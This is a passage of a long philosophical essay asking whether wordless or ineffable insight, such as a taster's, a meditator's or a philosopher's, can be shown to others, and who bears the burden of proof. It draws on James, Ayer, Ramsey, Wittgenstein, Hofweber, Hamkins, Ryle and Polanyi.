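# Can Insight Beyond Words Be Shown to Others? Wordless Knowledge, First-Person Reports and the Burden of Proof

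## What is being claimed, and what would count as showing it

An ineffable insight is an understanding that the person who has it cannot put into words. The idea that minds can grasp things language cannot express is about as old as philosophy. *Aesthetic Ineffability* (Jonas 2016) traces it from the Greek sophist Gorgias and the Daoist classics through Plotinus, Maimonides and Kant to Wittgenstein. It is a problem for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, because people mostly convince one another by stating what they know and giving reasons for it, and someone who claims an ineffable insight says they cannot do this. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person knows anything, whether anybody else could check, and who owes reasons to whom if nobody can. This report calls the person who claims the insight the claimant, and someone who has not had it and must decide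 what to make of the claim an outsider.

Three people each claim to know something. A wine taster is certain that two glasses of wine differ but cannot describe the difference. A meditator returns from a retreat and says he has seen the nature of the self, but when friends ask what it is like, he tells them that any description would mislead. A philosopher is sure of a thesis about free will and has given a clever rival every argument for it. The rival understood them all and was not persuaded.

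The meditator resembles the writer J. A. Symonds, whom the American psychologist and philosopher William James quotes in the Gifford Archives' *Lectures XVI and XVII*, on mysticism. Symonds describes a trance that came over him repeatedly until he was twenty-eight, in which space, time and sensation gradually dropped away until only a bare Self remained. He disliked the state partly because he could not describe it even to himself. The philosopher resembles Peter van Inwagen, who asks how he can go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, a philosopher of formidable ability, rejects the thesis and understands perfectly every argument for it. A commentator in Overcoming Bias' *Reasonable Disagreement* argues on van Inwagen's behalf that philosophers lack consensus, that the beliefs they can communicate do not explain why, and that some of their beliefs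 must therefore be incommunicable. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, because van Inwagen or Lewis could be making a mistake that neither has found.

### How far beyond words

Something is relatively ineffable if people cannot express it with the vocabulary they have, or to the people they are talking to. It is absolutely ineffable if nobody could ever express it. Jonas's trivial example of relative ineffability is her own name, which is ineffable to a stranger until she says it. Gäb (2020), in *Ineffability*, gives a more instructive example, an arithmetical notation with symbols only for the natural numbers, addition and subtraction. It cannot state that 5 − 7 = −2, because it has no symbol for a negative number. The proposition is still true, and anyone with ordinary notation can write it down.

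Gäb calls this weak ineffability, and it can be fixed by adding the missing term. He calls ineffability strong when a person has something in mind that no sign could convey to anybody. People can only give a word a meaning that they can form a concept of, so if they can form no concept of something, new vocabulary will not help. Gäb adds that this limit is relative to a type of mind, and a different sort of creature might easily say what humans cannot. "Absolutely ineffable" therefore has to mean that no human being could ever express it.

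Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks about a different case, truths that creatures like us could never represent in thought or language. If there are such truths, they don't help someone who claims wordless insight, because nobody has ever had one in mind. The meditator needs something stranger, an insight that a human being can grasp but cannot convey.

In his review of André Kukla's *Ineffability and Philosophy*, Sharfstein (2006) reports that Kukla thinks it rational to believe that the weak grade of ineffability occurs among human beings, and treats the higher grades as speculative possibilities. Kukla's weak cases include a small child's language, which is inadequate for much of what adults say, and blind people's vocabulary for colour. Sharfstein is less sure about the blind, some of whom talk about sight remarkably well; one man explained "dazzle" as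 a sudden brightness that stops a person seeing for a second. Sharfstein's own example is that people who have eaten oranges know what a friend means by "I'm eating an orange", while "I'm eating a mango" means little to someone who has never tried one. Any experience, mystical or not, is partly ineffable in this way if speaker and hearer do not share it. The taster's difference is very likely of this kind, and a few months among people who taste for a living might give her the words.

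### Kinds of knowledge

Whether a claimant knows anything depends on what sort of knowledge is meant. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, for instance that the Red Sox won the 2004 World Series. Knowing how is the knowledge involved in being able to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing or a quality, such as the taste of coffee. Duncan (2021), in *Suppose We Know Things*, complains that philosophers list all three in their textbooks and then proceed as if all knowledge, or all except knowing how, were propositional.

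The notion of acquaintance comes from Bertrand Russell. Duncan illustrates it with the colour of his coffee. He knows the colour as brown, which takes some background knowledge of truths, but he also knows the exact shade in front of him, for which he has no concept. An old puzzle about a speckled hen makes the difference sharper. Someone who sees all 48 of a hen's speckles is aware of 48 speckles, yet has no justification for believing that there are 48. Kriegel, in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*, points out that Russell never said people are acquainted with things of which they know no truths. Russell held that knowing a thing is logically different from knowing some truth about it, even if the two always come together. Farkas (2019), however, doubts in *Objectual knowledge* that knowledge of things is a distinct kind of knowledge.

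Kriegel remarks that acquaintance is plausibly neither true nor false, because truth and falsity arise only when someone takes a thing to be a certain way. Someone acquainted with a taste, or with their own bare consciousness, has not thereby got any proposition right. If the meditator's insight is only acquaintance, he may well know something his friends do not, but he has no truth about the self to offer them.

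### James's two marks

James's definition of mystical states includes both halves of the difficulty. He gives four marks and holds that two of them, ineffability and noetic quality, are enough. The subject of an ineffable state reports that it "defies expression", and other people can learn its quality only by having it themselves, much as a person needs a musical ear to know the value of a symphony. A state has noetic quality if it seems to its subject to give knowledge. Mystical states strike those who have them as insight into truths that ordinary reasoning does not reach, and they usually keep a certain authority afterwards. The other two marks are that the states pass quickly and that the subject feels passive in them. James said that his own constitution shut him out from such states almost entirely, so he wrote largely as an outsider.

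The two marks are hard to reconcile. If the mystic can say nothing about what he grasped, it is hard to see what he could have learned. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism*, "How can something completely ineffable be evidence for any claim?"

Several replies weaken the claim of ineffability. Classical mystics mostly meant that there was more to the thing than any language could convey, which leaves them free to convey some of it. The philosopher William Alston took them to mean that literal description is hard, and that metaphor and analogy remain. Jonas distinguishes expressing something, which captures its whole content, from describing it, which usually covers only parts. Anyone can describe Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* as a porcelain urinal turned into art, even though its meaning may be inexpressible. A claimant can likewise describe parts of an insight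 without expressing it. Augustine objected that to call God ineffable is already to say something about God, but the objection loses its force if "ineffable" is a comment on how well all the ordinary descriptions work.

Wayne Proudfoot, a scholar of religion, is more suspicious. He treats the word "ineffable" as a rule that no description shall apply, which protects the mystery. But nobody can describe the taste of coffee to a person who has never had any, and nobody has a motive to keep that taste mysterious. The example goes some way towards clearing the mystic of evasion. It doesn't support the noetic quality, the sense that the experience gives knowledge, because the coffee drinker is acquainted with a flavour but has had no revelation about the universe.

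Jonas's own solution is that the ineffable experiences that feel meaningful, in art, religion and philosophy alike, are cases of acquaintance with one's own Self, which is why they seem important and why no sentence conveys them. Yadav (2017), in *Ineffability and its Metaphysics*, objects that realising he has had too much coffee also involves acquaintance with himself, but has never seemed to him an ineffable insight. He adds that people who report communion with God will insist that their insight was about God. If Jonas is right, most religious claimants are mistaken about what they experienced, while the meditator has at least identified the object correctly.

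### Two claims in one

Separating the claimant's statement into two claims removes some of the confusion. Kukla and Walmsley (2004), in *Mysticism and Social Epistemology*, distinguish a substantive claim, that the claimant has grasped something true about how the world works, from an ineffability claim, that no words can express what the claimant grasped. The ineffability claim is itself easy to state. An outsider can accept either claim and reject the other.

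The meditator's sister can believe that he came upon an idea no words fit and still think the idea false. Gäb insists that ineffability implies nothing about truth or falsity. He also distinguishes it from paradox, since anyone can say "I am sleeping," even though nobody can be right in saying it.

Conversely, an outsider can deny that an insight is beyond words without doubting that the person has it. Conlon (2010), in *Against Ineffability*, argues that nothing is inherently beyond words and that the fault lies with the speaker. He compares this to people calling the stars innumerable because they can't count them, although there is some number of them. He reasons that language can generate sentences without limit, so in theory nothing can lie outside it. This doesn't follow, because Gäb's cut-down arithmetic also allows endless sentences, none of which mentions −2. But an outsider whom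 Conlon did persuade would have no reason to doubt the taster's palate, and would think only that she hadn't found the right word yet.

The ineffability claim is also harder to support than it looks. A taster who has searched for words and failed has decent evidence that she lacks them. But the claim is that nobody could ever find them, and her own failure is weak evidence about every possible speaker. Kukla and Walmsley grant the ineffability claim for the sake of argument and ask what outsiders should make of the substantive claim.

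### Experience, ability, truth

Asking a claimant to show their insight can mean asking them to show that an experience occurred, that they have an ability, or that they grasped a truth. Showing one of these does not establish the next.

Nitrous oxide is the clearest case of an experience that has not been shown to reveal a truth. James reports that people who inhale it seem to see depth beyond depth of truth, but the truth fades as they come round, and any words left over prove to be nonsense. Nobody doubts that they had the experience. James, who had tried the gas, could not help giving his own experiences some metaphysical significance, and he knew people who believed the trance was a genuine revelation. The leftover words are poor support for that belief. Under chloroform, Symonds felt God dealing with him directly. He woke in despair, convinced that it had all been an abnormal excitement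 of his brain, and then wondered whether he had really felt God after all. He never doubted that he had felt something, but he could not settle whether he had learned anything from it.

If the taster repeatedly picks out the odd glass with no label to help her, she has shown that she can tell the wines apart, but not that she is right about what the difference is, for example that one wine comes from older vines. Strictly speaking, she has not even shown that the wines taste of anything to her. Duncan discusses the philosopher Ned Block's "superblindsighter", an imaginary person who can take in and use information about the things around him without any conscious experience of them. A taster who took in information about wine in the same way would pass her test.

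Abilities might still count as evidence of something further. According to Sharfstein, Kukla thinks the present evidence for and against believing mystics is very weak, but that further data could settle the matter. Kukla also thinks an observer's attitude should depend on experience of the mystic's abilities and instructions. The strength of the evidence from abilities depends on how likely someone who was wrong about the self would be to have them too. A meditator who no longer loses his temper has shown something, but a comforting falsehood might also calm people.

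The philosopher's experience and ability are hardly in dispute. His rival grants that he is convinced and argues well, and the rival is equally convinced and argues equally well. They disagree only about whether the thesis is true, and neither can establish that by showing skill in argument.

### Who owes reasons

"Burden of proof" has two senses that are easily confused. In a debate, whoever asserts something must give reasons for it, and if they give none, the others need not concede the point. For a person making up their own mind, the burden of proof is a rule about whether to suspend judgement, lean towards no, or carry on believing when reasons are few or missing. Clifford's dictum that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence is a strict version of this second rule. According to the commentator in Overcoming Bias, van Inwagen complains that people apply the dictum to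 religious belief but not to their other beliefs.

The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same person. A taster who cannot describe the difference between the glasses and refuses every test rightly loses the debate. She may still be right to keep believing that the glasses differ, because her own tasting gives her a reason to, whether or not it gives anyone else one. The outsider who wins the debate has heard no good reason to think that the glasses differ, but that is not yet a reason to think they are the same.

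There are four competing views of these cases. The most demanding is that a person who cannot state something does not know it, so there is nothing to show. Others hold that wordless knowledge is ordinary, since everyone has it of tastes, faces and how to balance on a bicycle. On their view, a meditator's silence does not count much against his claim to know something. James and those who agree with him hold that an insight justifies belief for the person who has it but does not oblige anyone else to accept it. The fourth view is that other people can check such insights if they first complete the training that produces them.

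## The view that what cannot be stated is not known

On this view, to know something is to know that something is the case. If the self is an illusion, or the left-hand wine is older, people can say so in a sentence and ask what would count for or against it. Someone who cannot state what they claim to know has nothing that could be true, and so nothing they could know. The view's best-known defender took care to make it more than impatience with inarticulate people.

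### Ayer's argument

A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) made him the leading English representative of logical positivism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Positivists held that a statement has factual meaning only if experience could bear on whether it is true. Ayer argues that if a sentence could be true whatever a person went on to experience, then for that person it is either a tautology or not a genuine proposition, though it may still affect them emotionally.

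His case against the mystic comes at the end of the chapter *Critique of Ethics and Theology*, and runs roughly like this:

1. People may arrive at truths by any method, including intuition, and nobody can rule out in advance that mystics have a method of their own.
2. However someone arrived at a claim about the world, experience must be able to count for or against it.
3. So a person who had really learned something could either state it or at least indicate how others might test it.
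4. The mystic can do neither.
5. So the mystic has learned no facts, and his account of his vision is only indirect evidence about the condition of his own mind.

Ayer makes the opening concession to meet the complaint that outsiders who lack the mystic's faculty have no ground for denying that it works. He does not rule out in advance that it works. "We wait to hear what are the propositions which embody his discoveries," he writes, and he thinks the mystic has offered none.

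A claimant can satisfy Ayer either by putting what she knows into words or by proposing a test of it. The taster cannot describe the difference between her wines, but she can propose that somebody pour them into identical glasses and see whether she picks out the odd one. By Ayer's standard she may well have found something out. So the view is strongest when it is directed only at people who can offer neither words nor a test, and the meditator has so far offered neither.

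Defenders of religious experience answer that people may be directly aware of God in the same way that they are directly aware of a patch of yellow, so there is no reason to believe a man who reports seeing yellow but not a man who reports seeing God. Ayer replies that he is willing to believe both men about their sensations. But the man who reports yellow normally means that there is a yellow thing in front of him, which other people can look for, while the man who reports God normally means that a transcendent being exists, and Ayer thinks no observation could be evidence for that.

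On Ayer's account, the theist has said nothing about the world, so nobody can accuse him of saying anything false, and the atheist's denial is as empty as the assertion. An outsider who follows Ayer therefore cannot tell the meditator, as an ordinary sceptic might, that he is wrong about the self. She can only tell him that he has not yet made a claim. He could make one by saying that "I have seen the nature of the self" means that he no longer loses his temper, though he presumably means more than that. Ayer allows something similar for a man who uses "Jehovah is angry" to mean that it is thundering.

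Ayer would also have objected to the subject matter. In his next chapter he argues that being conscious of oneself is only remembering some of one's earlier states, and that a self behind those states cannot be observed. He cites David Hume, who looked inward for his self and always found some particular perception instead, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. Hume stated in one sentence much the sort of insight a meditator might gain on a retreat.

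The weak point is the claim that anyone who had acquired information could express it or devise a test for it. Ayer says that we know this, but his criterion of meaning doesn't establish it, because the criterion applies only to sentences and the meditator has not offered one. Ayer needs the premise that every truth a person can grasp can be stated or tested, which is what the claimant denies. The criterion also seems to fail its own test, since it does not look like a tautology and it is hard to think of an experience that would count against it. A positivist can present it as a proposal for how to use the word "meaningful", but a mystic can reject the proposal.

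Still, part of the argument survives without the criterion. Suppose nothing would ever happen differently for anyone if the meditator's insight were false rather than true. Then he could never notice a mistake, and it is unclear why he should be so sure he is right.

Positivists could hold all this and still be moved by the experiences themselves. Herbert Feigl, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, helped to found the Vienna Circle, the group from which the movement came. He writes that mountains, the ocean and above all the "message" (his quotation marks) of great music have at times overwhelmed him emotionally. A positivist can accept that the music overwhelmed him and still hold that nobody has produced a message that listeners could test.

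### Whistling

The claimant may fall back on saying that he grasps a true proposition but cannot express it. The most famous reply is from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey: "what we can't say we can't say, and we can't whistle it either." People usually quote this as a jibe at Ludwig Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*. Hacker, in *Was He Trying to Whistle It?*, describes a recurring theme of that book, that some things that cannot be put into words still make themselves manifest.

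Ramsey's remark about whistling originally addressed a different question, which was what "All men are mortal" means (*Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, 1931). The sentence looks like an endless "and" statement: this man is mortal, and that man is mortal, and so on. Nobody can write the whole of it out. With the remark, Ramsey refuses to suppose that there is an infinite conjunction there anyway, which we fail to express only because our symbols are too weak. He concludes that the sentence does not express a proposition but gives a rule for judging, something like "if I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal".

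Ramsey resists the same move, though he was not thinking about mystics. He offers a better account of what people have when they seem to have a proposition beyond our symbols, but he doesn't prove that there are no such propositions. The claimant might try the same. Perhaps the meditator gained a new rule, a changed habit of expecting and judging, rather than a new fact.

Ramsey thinks people can have the wrong rules even when all their beliefs about particular facts are true. He imagines that everyone had always supposed, for no reason, that strawberries would give them a stomach-ache, and so never ate any. Strictly speaking, they would believe nothing false, since "if I eat strawberries I shall have a pain" cannot be false of someone who never eats them. But Ramsey has eaten strawberries without pain, and his rule takes account of that. A meditator's new rule might be better than his friends'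 in the same way. But Ramsey's rules, such as "all men are mortal", are easy to put into words, so a claimant who treats his insight as such a rule loses his reason for calling it ineffable.

### Seeming right and being right

In his later work *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein gives an argument that does not depend on Ayer's criterion. He imagines a diarist who concentrates on a sensation, chooses a sign for it, and writes the sign down whenever the sensation returns. Nobody else could learn what the sign stands for.

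To use the sign correctly, the diarist must apply it to the same sensation as before. She can consult only her impression that it is the same, and if that impression is mistaken, nothing will ever correct it. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that one would like to say "whatever is going to seem right to me is ...". This only means that we can't talk about "right" here, so the diary entries have no function.

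In Wittgenstein's better-known picture, everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is by looking at their own. He points out that the boxes might all contain different things, or things that constantly change. If these people still had a use for the word "beetle", it would not be to name what is in the box.

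Ayer had come close to this in 1936 when he wrote about colour. On his account, two people have the same colour sense if they sort all colours in the same way. Someone might object that they could sort alike and still see quite different colours. Ayer answers that he can define another person's experience only through what he himself can observe, so there is no further, hidden difference between them. Many people find this hard to believe, and Frank Jackson tries to show that they are right with his story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physics of colour before she first sees any.

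Wittgenstein's argument is harsher on the meditator than Ayer's. Ayer complained that the mystic could tell other people nothing, but on Wittgenstein's argument the meditator may not be able to check his insight even for himself. Suppose he goes on a second retreat and reports that the same insight came back, only deeper. If he has only a strong sense of recognition to go on, he cannot check that it was the same insight, and a private name for it would not help. The taster also has only a sense of recognition when she first sips, but afterwards she can turn the glass over and read the label.

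One could object that she then has only another impression, that the label seems to read "B". If seeming right is never enough, labels are no use either. I think Wittgenstein could fairly reply that she can ask a neighbour to read the label or look again tomorrow, and either check could show that she was wrong, while the diarist has no such check. This is a good answer, but it makes the difference between them a matter of degree. A diarist whose sensation regularly came an hour before a migraine would have a partial check, and a meditator's insight might also regularly occur alongside something that can be checked.

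Wittgenstein's argument does not show that the meditator experienced nothing, or that what he grasped is false. How far people can trust their own reports of experience is a separate question. The argument applies to a language that only one person could understand, but the meditator talks to his friends in ordinary English and may have fellow meditators who think they know what he means. It also doesn't rule out discovering a truth in private that other people can later confirm. It has little bearing on acquaintance, since being directly aware of an exact shade of brown on one occasion involves no claim that the shade is the same as yesterday's.

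Scholars disagree about what Wittgenstein's private language argument was meant to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that many "refutations" of it targeted Norman Malcolm's influential 1954 review of *Philosophical Investigations*, in the belief that the review accurately represented Wittgenstein's thinking.

### Whether "ineffable" refutes itself

Augustine objected that calling a thing ineffable already describes it. If this objection worked against every claimant, the claim that something is ineffable would be false whenever anyone made it, and an outsider could reject it without considering evidence.

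The charge of paradox does not work against everyone who claims wordless knowledge. Hofweber separates ineffable objects from ineffable facts. An object about which nobody can say anything true seems paradoxical, but people can say plenty about a fact without being able to state it. A meditator can say that the fact he learned concerns the self, when he learned it, and that he cannot put it into words. Mystics, however, have usually talked about objects, such as God or the One, so they need a different reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several.

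One reply treats "ineffable" as a second-order word, which rules out ordinary descriptions but not itself. This is consistent, much as anyone can pronounce the word "unpronounceable". But a claimant who relies on this reply has to give up ordinary descriptions, and few do. The medieval mystic Meister Eckhart called God unnameable and above all names, but in saying so he named God. If the meditator says that the self is unreal, he is using one of the ordinary words he has just declared useless. If he drops the word to avoid the contradiction, he has told his friends nothing about the self.

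Some Buddhist writers go further and take back whatever they say. They write that reality is not reality, because it always differs from our concept of it, but that it is not not-reality either, and so on without end. This may be an excellent way to loosen someone's grip on concepts, but it never settles on a claim that an outsider could examine. The mystics who practised it still typically believed that there was a reality behind all the negations.

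William Alston reads "ineffable" as meaning only that literal description is hard, which easily removes the paradox. This reading helps with evidence only if someone can spell out the meditator's metaphor in literal terms, as an economist can explain a "nervous" market in terms of prices and trading volumes. Others can then investigate the insight, but it was sayable after all. If nobody can spell the metaphor out, an outsider has no way to tell whether it is apt or merely attractive.

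Richard Gale and Ninian Smart suggest that mystics use "ineffable" as an honorific for experiences they find especially valuable and intense. An honorific describes nothing, so it contradicts nothing. But it also tells outsiders only how the mystic feels, which is all Ayer thought mystics ever told us. The suggestion fits some cases badly. J. A. Symonds, for example, disliked his trances partly because he could not describe them, so he was unlikely to be honouring them when he called them indescribable.

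Wayne Proudfoot reads "ineffable" as a rule against description. Rules are neither true nor false, so this reading also avoids the paradox. But a rule is not evidence, and an outsider who never agreed to it does no wrong by attempting a description. Hofweber considers a similar reading of God's reply to Moses, "I am who I am", on which the lesson may be that people should not name God. That would limit what it is proper to say without limiting what language can express.

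Timing explains some of the difficulty. Speech draws distinctions, and in the states that mystics prize, the distinction between the person and what they are aware of is gone, so a person who starts describing such a state drops out of it. This doesn't show that they must fail to describe it afterwards, just as people who can't narrate falling asleep while it happens can still talk about it in the morning. According to the encyclopedia, people find it harder to describe the reality they believe they met in the experience than to describe what the experience was like.

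So a careful claimant need not contradict himself, and an outsider who wants to reject his claim will need a better reason than Augustine's.

### Facts that nobody could state

Ayer's argument relied on the premise that people can express or test anything they can learn. That premise would look much less secure if some facts could not be expressed at all. Nobody can give an example of such a fact, but Hofweber points out that people can have good general reasons to believe in things without having an example of them.

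Hofweber first sets aside facts that would merely take too long to state. One is the fact about how far each grain of sand on Earth lies from every other one. Each distance is easy to state, but with some 10²⁴ grains, nobody will ever have time to state them all. Hofweber is interested in facts that we could not represent even with unlimited time and memory. An alien who had such a fact in mind and had mastered our language would still be unable to communicate it to us.

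His most persuasive argument is an analogy with honeybees. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine creatures who stand to us as we stand to the bee and who could list facts that we cannot represent. Those facts would exist even if the creatures did not. In addition, human minds evolved to cope with stable, medium-sized things, and it would be surprising if that had equipped them to represent every fact. If the facts did coincide exactly with what humans can represent, the coincidence would need an explanation, which is hard to find.

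Hofweber notes that nobody opens a door, looks inside and sees something they cannot conceptualise, so that all they can say is "wow!" He explains why we never run into these facts with an analogy from arithmetic. Beings who knew only the whole numbers, positive and negative, and could only add, subtract and multiply would get another whole number from every calculation. They would conclude that whole numbers are all there is, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two of them. With division they would find the fractions at once. Our concepts may be closed in a similar way. When we ask for the cause or explanation of something we can represent, we get something else we can represent, and we never notice what lies in between. Hofweber infers that people should be modest about sweeping claims, such as that everything is material.

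A mystic should object at the outset, since mystics report, more or less, seeing something that no concept fits and being able to say little more than "wow". Hofweber is aware of the mystical case, in which people reach a true-or-false thought by fasting or meditating and cannot communicate it, but he sets it aside because he is asking about facts beyond human thought as well as human speech.

Because of that difference, the argument does not help the claimant, whose mind is human. Hofweber himself remarks that the ineffable, in his sense, is also unknowable, on the ordinary assumption that knowing something involves representing it. The bee example may cast doubt on the view that people can state every fact, but it does not show that anyone knows a fact he cannot state.

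In the end, Hofweber does not accept the conclusion either. All these arguments assume that facts and propositions are things that exist independently of our language, and that we can refer to some of them. On this common view, the words "that the self is an illusion" in "he believes that the self is an illusion" refer to one of these things. Hofweber thinks it more likely that such words specify what the man believes without referring to any object. If so, "we can express everything that is the case" only generalises over the instances that we can form in our own language. We can express every one of those, so the statement would be true, and even aliens with better technology could not express facts that we cannot.

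Hofweber anticipates the reply that this is a trick. He argues that there is no better way to put the question, and that the matter is largely an empirical one about how people use that-clauses. It is still hard to believe that studying the word "that" could reveal what aliens might know, and the example of the bees seems more convincing than the semantic argument. But neither helps someone who claims insight beyond words, since on Hofweber's view there are no unsayable facts to grasp, and the example of the bees would show only that there are some this person could not grasp.

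### More numbers than sentences

Mathematicians sometimes offer a proof that does not rely on aliens. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock, so in principle one could list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. No list can include all the real numbers, which are the numbers with endless decimal expansions. Given any list of them, one can construct a decimal that differs from the first number in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it is not on the list. There are therefore more real numbers than sentences, and some numbers must have no description. Hofweber's version applies this to facts. For each real number there is a separate fact, that it is a real number, and there are too many of these facts for the available sentences.

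Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the "math-tea argument", because one might hear it at a good mathematics tea. They accept it as long as the structure that definitions may use is fixed in advance. If definitions may use only the order of the numbers along the line, no number can be defined, because sliding the whole line keeps the order and can move any number to the place of any other. With addition and multiplication one can define √2 and the other algebraic numbers, those that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but not π. Richer structures allow more definitions, but each still has too few to cover all the real numbers, so most remain undefined.

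But the argument was supposed to show that some numbers cannot be described at all, and a number that cannot be defined in one structure may be definable in the next. To cover every description, the argument has to consider definitions over the whole universe of sets, and there it fails. Counting the definable numbers, or constructing a number that is not among them, requires a table that pairs each definition with the number it defines, and set theory has no formula for "x is the thing that this definition picks out".

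Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, explains why no formula of set theory can pair each description with the thing it picks out. Suppose there were such a formula. For any sentence σ, consider the description "σ holds, and x is the empty set". It picks out the empty set if σ is true and nothing if σ is false, so the formula would also define which sentences are true. Alfred Tarski proved that set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, so there is no such formula.

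Hamkins and colleagues show that the missing table is more than a technicality, because there may be no undescribed numbers. A model of set theory is a structure in which all the axioms hold. If the standard axioms are consistent, they have models in which every object, including every real number, has its own definition. The construction starts with a model that has a definable ordering of everything in it and removes every object without a definition. The axioms still hold, because whenever an object of some kind must exist, the first one in the ordering has a definition and so remains. Seen from outside, the remaining model has only as many objects as there are definitions. Inside it, the theorem that nobody can list the real numbers still holds, because the list that would refute it is not one of the model's objects. The math-tea argument would reach a false conclusion inside this model,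 since every real number there has a definition. John Myhill saw this as early as 1952 and called the argument fallacious.

This proves only that counting alone will not settle whether every real number in the actual universe has a description. Hamkins concludes that the question has to be argued outside ordinary mathematics, as a question about definability itself. He also shows that every countable model of set theory sits inside a larger one in which everything has a definition, so an object that cannot be described in the smaller model can be described in the larger one.

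Hamkins's eight-year-old son Horatio had a simpler answer: "tell me any number, and I'll tell you a description of it!" Hofweber replies to the counting argument in nearly the same way. He counts a fact as unsayable only if we could not state it even when given the objects it concerns. Anyone given a number can state that it is a number, so more numbers only mean more sayable facts. The claimant should not regret losing the argument, because the facts it concerned were of the kind "this is a real number", about numbers that nobody has ever had in mind.

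### An insight that is not of a truth

The meditator can avoid most of these difficulties by denying that his insight was of a truth. Ayer's argument and Ramsey's remark both concern true propositions. If the meditator's insight is more like acquaintance with a taste or an ability to balance, his being unable to state it is no objection.

Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that it is incoherent to suppose there are truths whose structure human beings could not in principle represent, but she still allows for ineffable insight into a non-propositional feature of reality. Her example is the explanation of why anything exists at all, which, on her view, people could grasp only by some non-conceptual intuition. The example is difficult because explanations ordinarily have the form "this because that", so someone who had understood why there is anything could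 presumably say what comes after "because". If nothing comes after it, it is unclear how having the explanation differs from no longer being troubled by the question.

Everyday examples work better. Hofweber observes that when someone says words cannot express how glad they are to see a friend, words can state the degree of gladness, since the person is very, very glad. But the words cannot make the friend feel it. He compares this to the fact that no words may be enough to get you on the last flight to Raleigh. In neither case has anyone failed to state a fact. The meditator could say the same about his retreat, and his friends should have no trouble believing him.

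But if his insight is neither true nor false, it doesn't conflict with anything anyone else believes. His sister thinks she has a lasting self, and he can no longer tell her that she is mistaken or that he has discovered something about selves that she has missed. He gives up the substantive claim, and with it the noetic quality that made the experience seem important. If he then draws any conclusion from the experience, for instance that the fear of death rests on a mistake, that conclusion is a proposition, and Ayer is entitled to ask what would count against it.

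The taster loses little by accepting this view, because she claimed only that the two wines differ, and someone can test her on that. The philosopher cannot accept it. Everyone involved, including his rival, can state his thesis about free will, but he claims to have seen that it is true.

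## The view that wordless knowledge is ordinary, and why words run out

A child who can ride a bicycle and someone who can pick out a friend's voice in a crowded room both know something, but neither could put much of it into words. Philosophers who regard wordless knowledge as ordinary think Ayer went wrong by considering only truths that people might state. If people know a great deal in other ways, a person's inability to state an insight hardly counts against her claim to have it. But these philosophers still have to explain what sort of knowledge this is and why it can't be passed on in words, because the answers determine whether anyone else can check it.

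### Knowing how

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic defence of the view that wordless knowledge is ordinary in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He attacks what he calls the prevailing doctrine about intelligence, on which practical activities earn the title "clever" only because of accompanying "internal acts of considering propositions" (quoted in Kremer, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*). On this doctrine, a good chess player plays well because she silently consults true maxims about chess.

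Ryle answers with the example of a strong chess player who tells a dull friend every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. The friend memorizes them and can recite them, but still plays stupidly. Another maxim won't help him, because he doesn't know how to use the ones he has. Ryle makes much the same point about reasoning. A pupil may understand an argument's premises and its conclusion without seeing that the conclusion follows. His teacher can add the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion, and he may accept that too and still not see it.

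This is some comfort to the philosopher who cannot persuade his rival about free will, since he may be able to recognize good arguments in a way that no extra premise would convey. But van Inwagen would have to say the same of David Lewis, who judged arguments as well as anyone and came to the opposite conclusion.

Ryle's best-known objection is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes from *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If people had to consider a proposition intelligently before doing anything intelligently, they could never start, because considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. A driver on an icy road, for example, might recall a rule that is correct for dry roads. To recall the right rule, she would first have to consider a proposition about which rule to recall, and another before that, and so on without end. Philosophers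 disagree about how to reconstruct the argument, but it seems to show that people can do some things intelligently without first considering a proposition. It doesn't show that they lack propositional knowledge when they do, because people constantly use such knowledge without stopping to consider it, as when someone who knows that a door opens inwards just pushes it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up his idea of tacit knowledge in the slogan that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the curve holds her up. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of her speed: 1/r = g tan θ / v², where r is the radius of the curve, θ the tilt, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists roughly follow this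 rule without having heard of it, and beginners who learn it still fall off. So the principle of riding can be put into words, but a person can know it in full and still lack the skill.

Jonas describes Polanyi and Harry Prosch's account of awareness, in which people attend to some things focally and to others only in a subsidiary way. Someone reading a letter attends to its meaning and hardly notices the paper, or even the language it is in. The philosopher Rafael De Clercq uses this account to explain why listeners cannot say what a bass line does for a piece of music. Once they listen to the bass line for its own sake, it no longer has quite the same effect. Jonas replies that nothing obviously prevents people from attending to how the parts fit together. Conductors do this as part of their job, so the problem seems more like the difficulty of doing two things at once than a limit on what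 people can say.

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that knowing how to do something is a kind of propositional knowledge. On their analysis, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* states it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way w, she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle and entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

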